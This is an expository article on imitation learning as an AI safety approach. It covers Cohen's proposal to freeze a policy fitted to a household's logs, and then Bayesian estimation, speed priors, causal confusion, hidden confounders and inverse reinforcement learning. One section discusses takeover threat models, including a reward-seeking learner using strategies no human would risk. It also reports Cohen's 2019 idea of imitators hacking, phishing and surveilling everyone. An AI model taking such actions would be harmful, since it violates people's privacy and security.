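# Estimating human policies from interaction logs, and the safety of frozen imitation models

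## The proposal to record people at work, fit a policy and freeze it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. A computer records what a person sees and does while driving a car, answering email or writing code, and a learning algorithm searches for a rule that would have produced much the same actions in the same circumstances. A program that follows this rule can then act in the person's place. AI safety researchers took an interest in the method because, if ordinary people are mostly safe to have around, an accurate copy of how they act might be safe too.

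The computer scientist Michael Cohen described a simple version of this proposal in a short forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). He proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and letting them respond at the keyboard. A learning algorithm would estimate how the group responds. The developers would stop the learning once they were satisfied, and the finished model would run without the people. It could run much faster than a person thinks, and in very many copies. Cohen wanted happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. The copies would inherit the group's attitudes. In the comments, he added that the residents would take turns at the keyboard, get time off and be able to work together.

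### The terms

What the household types is a series of actions. Everything that reaches it between one action and the next is an observation. The interaction log is the recorded sequence of both, in order. An invented fragment might look like this:

| Cycle | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A scanned invoice, with an instruction to check the sums | Types a corrected total of 412 into the ledger |
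| 2 | A notice that the supplier accepts the correction | Approves the payment |
| 3 | Thirty seconds of video from a warehouse camera | Files a report that the side door is open |

Cohen remarked that one action might be a big chunk of a computer program, and that nobody needs to predict a programmer's code character by character.

The household is the demonstrator, the person or group whose actions the model copies. The imitator is the model that later picks actions in the demonstrator's place. Each has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each next action given everything seen and done so far. A policy for the log above may give the report in cycle 3 a different probability depending on what happened in cycles 1 and 2, so it can describe people who remember, learn and change their minds. It gives probabilities rather than a single answer because people vary.

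Nobody can read the household's policy directly, so the learning algorithm starts from a set of candidate policies. Each candidate gets a prior weight, a probability assigned before any data come in; *w* on its own stands for the prior weight of the true policy. The log then shifts the weights. For a candidate π and a log of T cycles, the rule is

posterior weight of π ∝ prior weight of π × π(a₁ | h₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × … × π(a_T | h_T)

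where a₁ is the first recorded action, h₁ is everything that came before it, and so on. The posterior is the full set of these weights, scaled so that they add up to 1. Only the probabilities of actions enter the product. The imitator need not predict which invoice will arrive next, only what the household will do about it.

In an example with just two candidates, the first starts with a prior weight of 0.1 and gives each recorded action a probability of 0.8, while the second starts with 0.9 and gives each recorded action 0.4. Each cycle doubles the ratio of the first candidate's weight to the second's. The second still leads by 9 to 8 after three cycles, but after the fourth the first leads with a posterior weight of 0.64.

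Cohen's proposal keeps only the candidate with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The model is then frozen, meaning that its parameters, or chosen hypothesis, no longer change once it is in use. Keeping one candidate reduces the computation needed to run the model, because the computer no longer has to track the others, and Cohen noted that a prior favouring fast policies would reduce it further. The result depends heavily on T, the number of cycles recorded before the freeze. If the first candidate in the example is the true one, developers who froze at T = 3 would have kept the wrong policy, and the frozen model would contain no record of how close the posterior probabilities had been. Cohen thought that running the model is safe if T is large enough.

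### Copying a person and pursuing a reward

Imitation is usually contrasted with reinforcement learning, in which a program picks its actions to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. A reinforcement learner given the invoices might get a point for every bill it settles. If it finds a way to settle bills that no bookkeeper would think of or dare to use, it is rewarded for using it. An imitator trained on the log is scored on predicting what the household would do, so an action the household would never take counts as a bad prediction, however clever it is.

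Cohen and Hutter (2025) use this difference to argue for the whole approach in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They write that developers train long-term planning agents to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A program that gained such control and accepted extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of anybody. The argument assumes a model that acts like its demonstrator and leaves open how to obtain one.

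### What "safe" means here

The 2019 post did not define "safe". *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gave a usable definition, under which an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time should stay unlikely with the imitator acting instead. The paper proved a bound of this kind for a model that keeps consulting the demonstrator, so the theorem does not cover a frozen model, though the definition still applies to one.

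One advantage of the proposal is that nobody has to list forbidden outcomes, because the household's own conduct sets the standard. Another is that it does not assume a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Cohen and colleagues observed that people put up with one-in-ten misfortunes all the time, while most truly devastating events have less than a 1% chance of happening in a world run largely by humans. A rise from 1% to 2% is therefore much less alarming than a rise from one in a billion to 1%, even though the two increases are almost the same size. If people practically never do something, there may be a very good reason, but the model does not need to represent that reason as long as it practically never does the same thing either.

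The standard is relative, though, so a model that leaks a client's records one month in ten passes if the household would leak them just as often. Several commenters on the 2019 post pressed this point, arguing that people behave well mainly in familiar conditions, and less well when they gain a lot of power.

Whether a frozen model meets the standard depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the estimate is accurate, whether it stays accurate in use, and whether anyone can check either of these.

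An estimate can be wrong because the log is too short, as in the two-candidate example, or because the true policy is not among the candidates. Cohen assumed a set of candidates "which includes the truth", an assumption known as realizability. He also assumed unlimited computation, but added that real developers would have to use heuristics and approximations. Two years later, Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that a computational model of a demonstrator will always differ somewhat from the actual demonstrator.

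Even a good estimate may perform badly once it starts to act. The log contains situations that resulted from the household's actions, but the model will face situations that result from its own, and these can drift until they barely resemble the log. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients. A relationship with a real client does not restart after a mistake, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients will want. The 2019 proposal would also put the copies in circumstances that the recorded people never faced. One commenter pointed out that the copies would have to make plans in a world where they can duplicate themselves, think faster with more hardware and never get a hug. Cohen replied that this was why he wanted to imitate a household. Imitating a household presumably addresses the lack of human contact, but not the duplication.

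In Cohen's proposal, developers freeze the policy "once we're satisfied", but he does not explain in the post what should satisfy them. In the comments he suggested freezing it when the entropy of the posterior is low enough, meaning that nearly all the weight is on very few candidate policies. He also granted that there is no obvious way to read this entropy off an ordinary neural network. It is easy to confuse with the entropy of the model's predictions. If nearly all the weight is on a policy that chooses between two options by tossing a coin, the posterior has low entropy even though the prediction is maximally uncertain between those options. Low posterior entropy also doesn't show that the favored policy is correct. If the true policy is not among the candidates, it shows only that one wrong candidate has far more weight than the others.

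### What the proposal was for

Cohen wanted to know whether imitations of people could stop anyone from building a dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities or more. The means he had in mind were either a singleton (a single decision-making power with no rival in the world) or global coordination backed by preventive policing. The tasks he listed for the imitators included monitoring computers and individuals, hacking, phishing, writing code, making money, managing other imitators and reporting to their bosses.

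Cohen was pretty sure that 7 billion copies would be enough for the plan, with one to watch each person on Earth, and he thought one copy could realistically watch ten people. He found it plausible that further discussion could convince him that 1,000 would be enough, or that ten copies could earn enough to pay for more computers to run more copies, which could then earn more in turn. But he said he was not prepared to defend any number low enough to make the plan obviously viable. He also thought it would be neither trivial nor hopeless to persuade every serious AGI laboratory that running a superhuman AGI would be unconscionably dangerous and that they should stick to imitating humans, which the plan also required.

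By 2025, Cohen and Hutter had scaled back their proposal. They now ask regulators to restrict the spread of long-term planning agents and to treat imitation learners differently, so that burdensome rules for the safer algorithms do not stall the effort against the dangerous ones. They no longer ask imitators to police anything. This version needs imitation to be safe, but it does not need a large number of imitators to exist before somebody builds an AGI. The 2019 version did, and its critics doubted that they could be built in time.

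### Whether imitation can arrive in time

The cryptographer Wei Dai made the main objection in the comments. He argued that human imitations accurate enough to be safe are a much smaller target than human-level AGI, because there are many more ways to be generally capable than to be capable in just the way a particular household is. Building them should therefore take more computation or more research, as well as a special kind of data that is expensive to collect. If so, dangerous AGI will arrive before the imitations that were meant to prevent it.

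Wei Dai was building on Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose critique of a related plan by the researcher Paul Christiano appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argued that it is harder to build a Go program whose play a scholar cannot tell apart from that of the old master Shuusaku than to build one that beats him. Similarly, a human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Eli, a reader who kept notes on the critique, explained that imitation is a very exact target.

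Cohen answered that the two modelling jobs are about equally hard. A reinforcement learner has to model a world that includes people, while an imitator has to model a household whose members have their own models of the world. The reinforcement learner must also plan, and planning against opponents generally takes a great deal of computation.

Wei Dai thought this skipped the step of finding a good learner. He thought AGI would probably come from a crude search method, such as trial-and-error adjustment of a neural network or simulated evolution, that uses a great deal of computation to find a smarter learning algorithm. That algorithm can then learn about people efficiently from whatever data it gets. The crude search needs no data about humans in particular, while the imitation project seems to need the crude search to find an accurate model of humans directly. Cohen replied that this compares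 a finished learner with an unfinished one, because if crude search can find a smart general agent, it can also find a smart general predictor, which is no more complicated. Developers can then train the predictor on the household's log.

This seems right, but it doesn't answer Wei Dai's other point, which is about how much detail an imitator needs. An agent with a goal can model people as coarsely as the goal allows, whereas an imitator has to model their biases, their slips and even the memories that a photograph happens to stir up, because nobody knows which parts of a mind it can safely approximate. Cohen replied that the imitator has to predict people only in the situations they will actually be in. If the household's job is to watch video and report anything suspicious, the model never has to work out how its members would run a spy agency. A planning agent, by contrast, must consider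 many courses of action that it will never take.

He conceded that reinforcement learning needs far less data and intelligence than imitating a human does for chess, and somewhat less for driving. But he argued that taking over the world is different because it requires a good model of how people reason strategically and how to fool them, and he suggested that this might be the crux of their disagreement. Wei Dai accepted the claim about strategic modeling for the sake of argument, but still saw a risk that an AI could work out how to kill everyone without such a model.

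Cohen's estimate of the race depends on this crux. Suppose a careful team has *f* times the computing power of its nearest reckless rival, and both must learn to predict people before they can do anything decisive. The careful team learns this first, and on a naive estimate it could be running about *f* imitators by the time the rival catches up. Freezing the model allows it to run more, because training takes much more computation than running a copy, and the training hardware can switch to running copies. The plan therefore works if *f* imitators, or some multiple of *f*, are enough. But the careful team loses this head start if the rival can skip learning to predict people. Wei Dai added that the rival could also build a profitable AI for jobs that don't require modelling humans, and so begin its own cycle of earning and expanding earlier. Cohen called that a good point. Wei Dai remained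 sceptical of the proposal, but no more so than of other approaches to AI safety, and thought it might deserve a place in a portfolio of approaches.

Another commenter asked whether collecting the data would take an enormous amount of observation time. Cohen said it would, "although we could start now", and expected that developers could gather similar data in many other ways.

The language models developed since then partly support both sides. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading ones as reinforcement learners penalized for straying from a "base policy" that only predicts. General prediction of human output was therefore possible before AGI, roughly as Cohen expected of crude search. But a model that predicts text from millions of writers is far from a faithful copy of one well-chosen household, and developers went on to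 train these predictors for reward.

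## Fitting a policy to recorded actions

The rule for weighing candidate policies uses the probabilities they gave to the recorded actions and does not use the probabilities of the observations. This follows from Bayes' rule, in which a candidate's posterior weight is its prior weight times the probability it gives to all the data, divided by the sum of that product over all candidates.

The data here are a whole interaction log, so both the world and the person contribute to its probability. The world produces each observation with some probability, written μ, and the person then picks an action with a probability that depends on the candidate π. For a log of T cycles,

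P(log | π) = μ(o₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × μ(o₂ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × … × π(a_T | h_T)

Call the product of all the μ factors M. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior weight of π = [w(π) × M × π(a₁ | h₁) × … × π(a_T | h_T)] ÷ Σ [w(π′) × M × π′(a₁ | h₁) × … × π′(a_T | h_T)]

where the sum runs over every candidate π′. M appears in the top line and in every term of the sum, so it cancels. This is why Cohen and colleagues could prove results about imitation without assuming anything about how the environment behaves.

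The cancellation requires M to be the same whichever candidate is true. If a hidden fact affects both what the person does and what they see next, the factors no longer separate. Several of the faults described below arise from this.

### Three ways to use the posterior

Suppose a clerk approves eight of ten requests and refuses two. There are three candidate policies, and for simplicity each approves every request with its own fixed probability.

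| Candidate's probability of approving | Prior weight | Probability of the log | Prior × probability | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.00430 | 0.00258 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.00519 | 0.00052 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.00098 | 0.00029 | 0.09 |

The third column for the first candidate is 0.9⁸ × 0.1², and the others are calculated the same way. Maximum likelihood ignores the prior and selects 0.7, the candidate under which the log is most probable. The MAP estimate is 0.9, because its prior is six times as large as that of 0.7, which outweighs its slightly worse fit. The Bayes mixture averages all three candidates' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. It gives an approval probability of 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 0.835.

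If the clerk went on approving exactly eight requests in ten, the MAP estimate would still be 0.9 after ninety decisions but would have changed to 0.7 after a hundred. A model frozen at ninety decisions would refuse requests half as often as the clerk does. After a hundred decisions, the mixture predicts approval with a probability of about 0.796. This is very near the clerk's real rate, even though no candidate has that rate, because the mixture averages the candidates' predictions. With enough data, the MAP estimate's predictions would also converge on the real rate if it were among the candidates.

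A mixture takes more computation to run, and it has a subtler defect that Wei Dai raised with Cohen in 2019. If the program draws a new candidate for every action, it may answer one question using a candidate on which the weather is fine and the next using a candidate on which it is raining. Cohen agreed, and proposed drawing one candidate and keeping it until a human next picks an action. With a frozen model, no human picks any more actions, so the program would keep its first candidate permanently. In the clerk's case, that candidate would have about a one in four chance of differing from the MAP estimate.

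### Priors by length and by running time

The clerk's prior weights were invented. With infinitely many candidates, the developers need a rule for assigning the weights. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving every program that computes a policy a weight proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Taking logarithms shows that, under this prior, the MAP estimate is the program with the smallest total of length and log loss, both in bits, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the action taken. Extra detail is therefore favoured only if it reduces log loss by more bits than it adds to the program's length. Suppose a clerk always refuses one unusual kind of request, and a program needs 20 extra bits to include this habit. A shorter program that gives each such refusal a probability of one in ten incurs about 3.3 bits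 of log loss each time, so the longer program has the smaller total only from the seventh refusal. If the request comes once a year, that takes seven years of recording. Habits of this sort, such as what a person does in a rare emergency, may be the ones that matter most for safety.

Program length also depends on the programming language, and Cohen and colleagues concede that there are no clear criteria for choosing one. The prior is therefore somewhat arbitrary, though well defined.

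A speed prior penalises running time as well. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first in 2002, and *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) introduced a variant and proved how well it predicts. Each prior gives a program a weight of roughly 2⁻ᵖ, where p is a penalty. The table compares the penalties for two invented programs that fit a log equally well, one 100 bits long that takes 2⁴⁰ steps and one 120 bits long that takes 2¹⁰.

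| Prior | Cost of a program with length *l* and running time *t* | Short, slow program | Long, fast program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | *l* | 100 | 120 |
| Filan and colleagues' speed prior | *l* + log₂ *t* | 140 | 130 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2*l* + log₂ *t* | 240 | 250 |

Under the new variant, doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length, and the fast program gets more weight. Schmidhuber's version counts length twice, so the short program gets more weight despite being about a billion times slower. The name "speed prior" is therefore only loosely accurate.

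Either version gives much less weight to outputs that take longer to compute. Filan and colleagues prove that the outputs no program can produce within *t* steps together receive at most 1/*t* of the total weight under their prior. Their main theorem is that the extra loss from predicting with this prior instead of the true distribution grows no faster than the square root of *n* log *n* over *n* predictions, so the average extra loss per prediction shrinks towards zero. But the theorem covers only true distributions that a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time.

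Outside that range, a speed prior can rule out the true policy, either outright or in effect. Cohen and colleagues mention restricting the candidates to programs that run in linear time, meaning the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length. A true policy that needs more time has a prior weight of zero, and its weight stays at zero however much data is collected, because updating only multiplies the prior weight.

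A gradual penalty can have the same effect. If the true policy's running time doubled with every recorded action, its penalty would increase by one bit per action. A fast but wrong candidate that loses less than one bit per action would then stay ahead of it forever.

A human brain does a limited amount of work per keystroke, so a full simulation of one would probably satisfy a linear-time limit if the limit allowed a large enough constant. A developer's computing budget is far tighter and would probably exclude such a simulation. These priors also don't save computation in themselves. Filan and colleagues' version takes doubly exponential time to compute in general, and they leave practical applications to future work.

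### What neural networks do instead

In practice, developers train a neural network on pairs of situations and recorded actions, a method called behaviour cloning. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine what it computes) to reduce the log loss on the recorded actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that minimising this loss amounts to maximum likelihood over whole sequences of events. Plain behaviour cloning on the clerk's log would therefore return 0.7.

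To get a MAP estimate, developers have to add a term for the prior. The standard candidate is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training. If the parameters have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior centred on zero, the negative logarithm of that prior is a constant plus a multiple of the sum of their squares, so assuming this prior is the same calculation as penalising large parameters.

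*On the Overlooked Pitfalls of Weight Decay and How to Mitigate Them* (2020) argues that this equivalence cannot account for the success of weight decay. Prior knowledge should not depend on how long a network is trained, but the paper's experiments contradict this. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) notes that the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an influential image classifier, reported that weight decay lowered the error on the training data itself. A true prior trades some fit to the data for plausibility, so it should not improve the fit. Weight decay therefore works at least partly by helping the training itself.

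Weight decay favours small parameters, which is also different from favouring short or fast programs. A network of fixed size takes about the same time to run whatever its parameter values, so weight decay does not favour speed.

The larger gap is that training may not find the MAP estimate. The MAP estimate is the best of all the candidates, and finding it for certain requires comparing them all. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts with one setting of the parameters and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it never evaluates most of the candidates. If a much better policy lies far from the path, the training run ends without any sign that it exists. Theorems about the MAP estimate therefore apply to a trained network only if we also assume that the search found something close to it.

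### Inputs that predict an action without causing it

Even a perfect search can return the wrong policy when two candidates fit the log equally well but behave differently when deployed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from camera images showing both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. "Brake when the light is on" predicts the recorded driver's braking very well, but a car following that rule does not brake for pedestrians, because its light comes on only after it has started braking. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked has to learn from the road, and it drives well.

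The fault comes from giving the network too much information. To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the inputs in several simple control tasks and video games. Networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match networks without it or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted held-out recorded actions better but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Wang and others from a photorealistic driving game. Lower values are better for every measure except distance.

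| Inputs | Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Results varied widely between runs, particularly for collisions, but the difference was in the same direction throughout. A developer who chose between these networks by their score on recorded data would have chosen the network that drove worse.

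This is awkward for the household proposal, because a policy there depends on everything seen and done so far, including the previous action. People often repeat their actions, so a model that mostly repeats the last action can score well on a log and then, once it runs alone, keep repeating its first action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a widespread special case of causal confusion. Its method needs only the recorded data, but it relies on knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading input.

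De Haan and colleagues do not assume this. They train one network to represent a policy for every possible subset of the inputs, then identify the right subset by asking the expert about situations where the policies disagree, or by running the policies and measuring the reward. Neither method is possible with only a finished log, because the first requires an expert who is still available and the second requires a reward and a setting where mistakes do little harm.

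### What the person knew and the log lacks

The opposite fault is a log that omits information the person acted on. Suppose the clerk handled ten requests that looked alike on the screen, and refused two because a colleague phoned to warn of fraud. The log holds only what was on the screen. A candidate policy that approves each request with 80% probability fits this log very well, but it refuses requests at random. On average, it would approve 1.6 of the two fraudulent requests and refuse 1.6 of the eight honest ones.

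*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses a deterministic expert who uses hidden context. In general, no policy given only the recorded state can reproduce this expert's action in every context. The policy that matches the expert most often takes the expert's most frequent action in each state. In the clerk's case, that policy approves everything, including fraud, and so keeps none of the clerk's caution.

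Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate this kind of gap from noise that is hidden from the expert as well. They use airline pricing as an example. The staff who set profit margins know about seasons and events that the dataset omits. The recorded prices also move with operating costs that the staff did not know when they set the margin. In symbols,

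recorded action = expert's policy(state, what only the expert saw) + noise

If the noise lasts for several steps, it affects the current price as well as recent states and prices. Behaviour cloning then learns the resulting pattern between the recent past and the current price as part of the expert's policy. More data does not correct this, because the pattern is present in the data.

Shao and colleagues remove it with instrumental variables, a technique from econometrics. They assume that the noise at one time is independent of the noise *k* steps earlier, so the history up to *k* steps ago is unrelated to the current noise. They then look for a policy whose errors average zero given that history. Their algorithm first learns to predict the recent history and action from the older history, and then fits a policy to those predictions. It beat earlier methods in a toy version of the pricing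 problem and in simulated robot control. The method requires that the noise add to the action, and developers have to know *k* or an upper bound on it. The method weakens as *k* grows because the older history becomes less informative about the present.

Information that only the expert had is harder to recover. Shao and colleagues can at best offer an average of the expert's choices over whatever the history leaves uncertain. That average can be close if earlier events reveal what the expert knew, but the clerk's phone call leaves no trace in the history before the refusal.

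*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a test for whether behaviour cloning is feasible despite hidden influences. The test requires a diagram of what affects what, which somebody has to draw first because a log does not include one.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extended such methods to longer tasks. In test environments with hidden influences, every method that ignored causality failed to learn meaningful behaviour, while the paper's methods did well and sometimes surpassed the expert. These environments were designed to have hidden influences, so the result does not show how often ordinary logs contain them. The methods also draw on techniques for inferring the expert's goal. Surpassing the expert can be useful, but the safety argument for imitation relies on a model that does what the person would do, not something better.

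### The model's own actions as false evidence

While the expert is acting, the history of actions can help a model infer what the expert knew. Once the model takes over, the history fills up with the model's own actions, which carry no information about what any expert knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model can go wrong by treating its own actions as evidence of an expert's knowledge.

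Their smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from many recordings of this. The recordings do not state where the prize was. Given a recording in which the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that box 1 holds the prize. When the model must choose, it picks a box at random, since each is equally likely to hold the prize. If it picks box 1 and applies the same inference to its own choice, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is still one half.

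Ortega and colleagues trace the error to one factor. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the observation that follows.

- If the expert acted: posterior of θ ∝ P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)
- If the model acted: posterior of θ ∝ P(θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

The second line drops the probability of the action, because the model chose the action without knowing θ. It keeps the probability of the observation, which does not cancel as it did in the clerk's case, because θ affects what comes out of the box. The model can therefore learn from the effects of its actions.

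A second example shows how the error can repeat. An expert chooses among five slot machines, playing the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. This loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best one, relative to any other machine, by three. But if the model counts its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six. Together, the two updates double the odds, so each loss on machine 3 makes the model more confident in it. Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of twenty rounds for each method. With the error, two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine or kept returning to it. With the correct rule, all three ended up playing mostly the best one. The arithmetic explains these results, though three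 runs per method are only an illustration.

The posterior formula in Cohen and colleagues includes this correction at the level of whole policies, since it multiplies only over the steps at which the demonstrator chose the action. A frozen network has no such formula to which the correction could be applied. Its input includes its own past actions, but all the past actions in its training data were chosen by humans.

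Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the model act during training, have an expert state what they would have done at each step, and score the model on that. This requires an expert who is present and knows θ. Recordings are not enough in general, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Adding more recordings does not solve this, since another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a different θ. In 2021 they called learning from recordings alone an open problem and said it would take assumptions about the hidden variable. Shao and colleagues' assumptions about noise are one example. The problem is small when observations make θ obvious.

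Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related effect in language models. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common words with numbers, and asked it to keep a running total as they named words one at a time. They then edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn. This was true even of models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history had no errors.

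The totals involve no hidden fact about the world. The wrong answers suggest that the transcript is by somebody who makes mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the models continue the text in the most likely way. Removing the earlier turns reduced the effect. The "thinking" models tested, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show it at all. But developers had trained those models by reinforcement learning to get answers right, and Sinha and colleagues suspect that this may be part of the reason. If so, the effect disappeared partly because the training made the models imitate less.

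### Logs pooled from many people

One household produces data slowly, so developers will want to pool logs from many. Suppose two clerks contribute equally, one who approves 90% of requests and one who approves 50%. A memoryless model trained on the pooled log approves 70%, which matches neither clerk's policy.

A model with memory instead uses the earlier actions to infer which clerk it is probably imitating, and when it runs alone, those actions are its own. After five approvals in a row, it assigns the lenient clerk a probability of about 0.95 and continues to act like that clerk. This is harmless if the clerks differ only in temperament, since the result is the same as picking a clerk at random and imitating them throughout. It is dangerous if the lenient clerk approved more requests because someone had already checked them, since the model then treats five of its own sampled actions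 as evidence of a check.

Cohen suggested pooling the logs by joining them into one long history and putting a household's unique identifier before each observation that household received. The operator can then make the model imitate household 2 by putting that household's identifier before each new observation, and the model can still learn from everyone's data. With identifiers, the model no longer has to infer from its own approvals which clerk it is copying. But it will still approve 90% of requests under the lenient clerk's identifier, whether or not anyone has checked them, unless the log also recorded the checks.

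## Inferring the goals behind recorded actions

A clerk who approves payments because a colleague has already checked them will presumably stop if the checks stop. A policy fitted to a log of approvals doesn't capture this, because the checks took place in every week the log covers. To predict what the clerk would do in a week without checks, a model needs some estimate of the clerk's goals.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the goal behind a person's recorded actions. It represents the goal as a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how good it is. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with the actions and searching for a reward function that would account for them. Developers assume that the person has a planner, a procedure that takes a goal and some beliefs about how the world works and returns a policy. If they know the planner,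 they can run it on each candidate goal and see which goals lead to the recorded behaviour.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give the usual reason for inferring a reward function from recorded actions instead of copying the policy directly. A reward function is generally shorter and more robust than the policy it leads to, and a program can use it to compute a new policy when the environment changes.

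### The noisily rational planner

The standard planner works out the value of each available action and usually picks a good one. The value counts the reward at hand plus whatever the person could still collect later by acting as well as possible:

Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected value of the situation that follows)

Here s is the situation, a the action, R the reward function and γ a discount rate below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The probability of an action is then

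P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q*(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q*(s, a′))

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to the person. Researchers call someone who acts this way noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If two actions differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 5. Larger differences in value have the same effect as a larger β, so the model predicts that people make large mistakes less often than small ones. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a log can determine only the product of β and the rewards.

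### Two goals behind one log

Suppose an auditor reviewed every payment in a log. Ten of the payments looked suspicious, and the clerk held nine and let one through. The clerk may want to stop fraud, or may only want to avoid blame. Under either goal, holding a payment lowers the clerk's reward by 1 point because it takes effort. Letting a suspicious payment through lowers the reward by 3 points if the goal is to stop fraud, whether or not an auditor will see it. If the goal is to avoid blame, it lowers the reward by 3 points only when an auditor will see it. For simplicity, β is 1 and later consequences don't count.

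| Goal | Advantage of holding, audited | Probability of holding, audited | Advantage of holding, unaudited | Probability of holding, unaudited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop fraud | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Avoid blame | 2 | 0.88 | −1 | 0.27 |

The log has the same probability under both goals, 0.88⁹ × 0.12, or about 0.038. The posterior therefore equals the prior, and ten thousand more audited payments would not change that. A single suspicious payment that nobody audited would provide more evidence than all of them. If the clerk held it, the odds in favour of the fraud goal would rise by a factor of about 3.3.

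### Sampling goals from the posterior

Since a log usually fits more than one goal, Ramachandran and Amir proposed assigning a probability to every reward function. They assume that the expert is pursuing reward rather than exploring, and that the expert's policy does not change over time or depend on earlier events. The probability of the log given a reward function is then the product of the noisily rational formula over all recorded steps, and Bayes' rule combines it with a prior over reward functions, as it did for policies. The prior can be uniform, or concentrated on rewards near zero if most situations hardly matter. For tasks with a few valuable destinations, they suggest a prior with peaks at low and high rewards.

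There are far too many reward functions to list, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, wanders among them:

1. Pick a random reward function from a grid and compute the best policy for it.
2. Pick one of its neighbours on the grid at random.
3. Check whether the old policy is still the best one under the neighbour. If it isn't, repair it with a few steps of planning.
4. Move to the neighbour if it has a higher posterior probability. If its probability is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
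5. Repeat from step 2, and average the reward functions visited.

The third step saves most of the computation because neighbouring reward functions usually have the same or nearly the same best policy. The average in the last step approximates the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that planning for this mean reward gives the smallest expected loss under the posterior. In simulated tasks with between 10 and 1,000 situations, their method recovered rewards and policies much more accurately than Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's original IRL algorithm from 2000.

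### Keeping only the most probable goal

*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) shows that the posterior mean of the reward function can lead to a different policy from the expert's. Its example is a chain of five positions, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and no reward in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The best policy is to try to move right from every position, and the log shows an expert doing so. Although Choi and Kim centred the prior on the true rewards, the posterior mean was a reward function under which the best action at the left end is to stay there. The MAP reward function led to the expert's policy.

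The mean reward function fails here because it averages over every reward function with any posterior weight, including many under which the expert's behaviour would have been a mistake. This does not contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which concerns the average loss across all the goals that might be true. But a developer who wants a copy of the expert presumably cares more about matching what the expert did. The Bayes mixture of policies doesn't have quite this defect, because it averages predictions rather than rewards.

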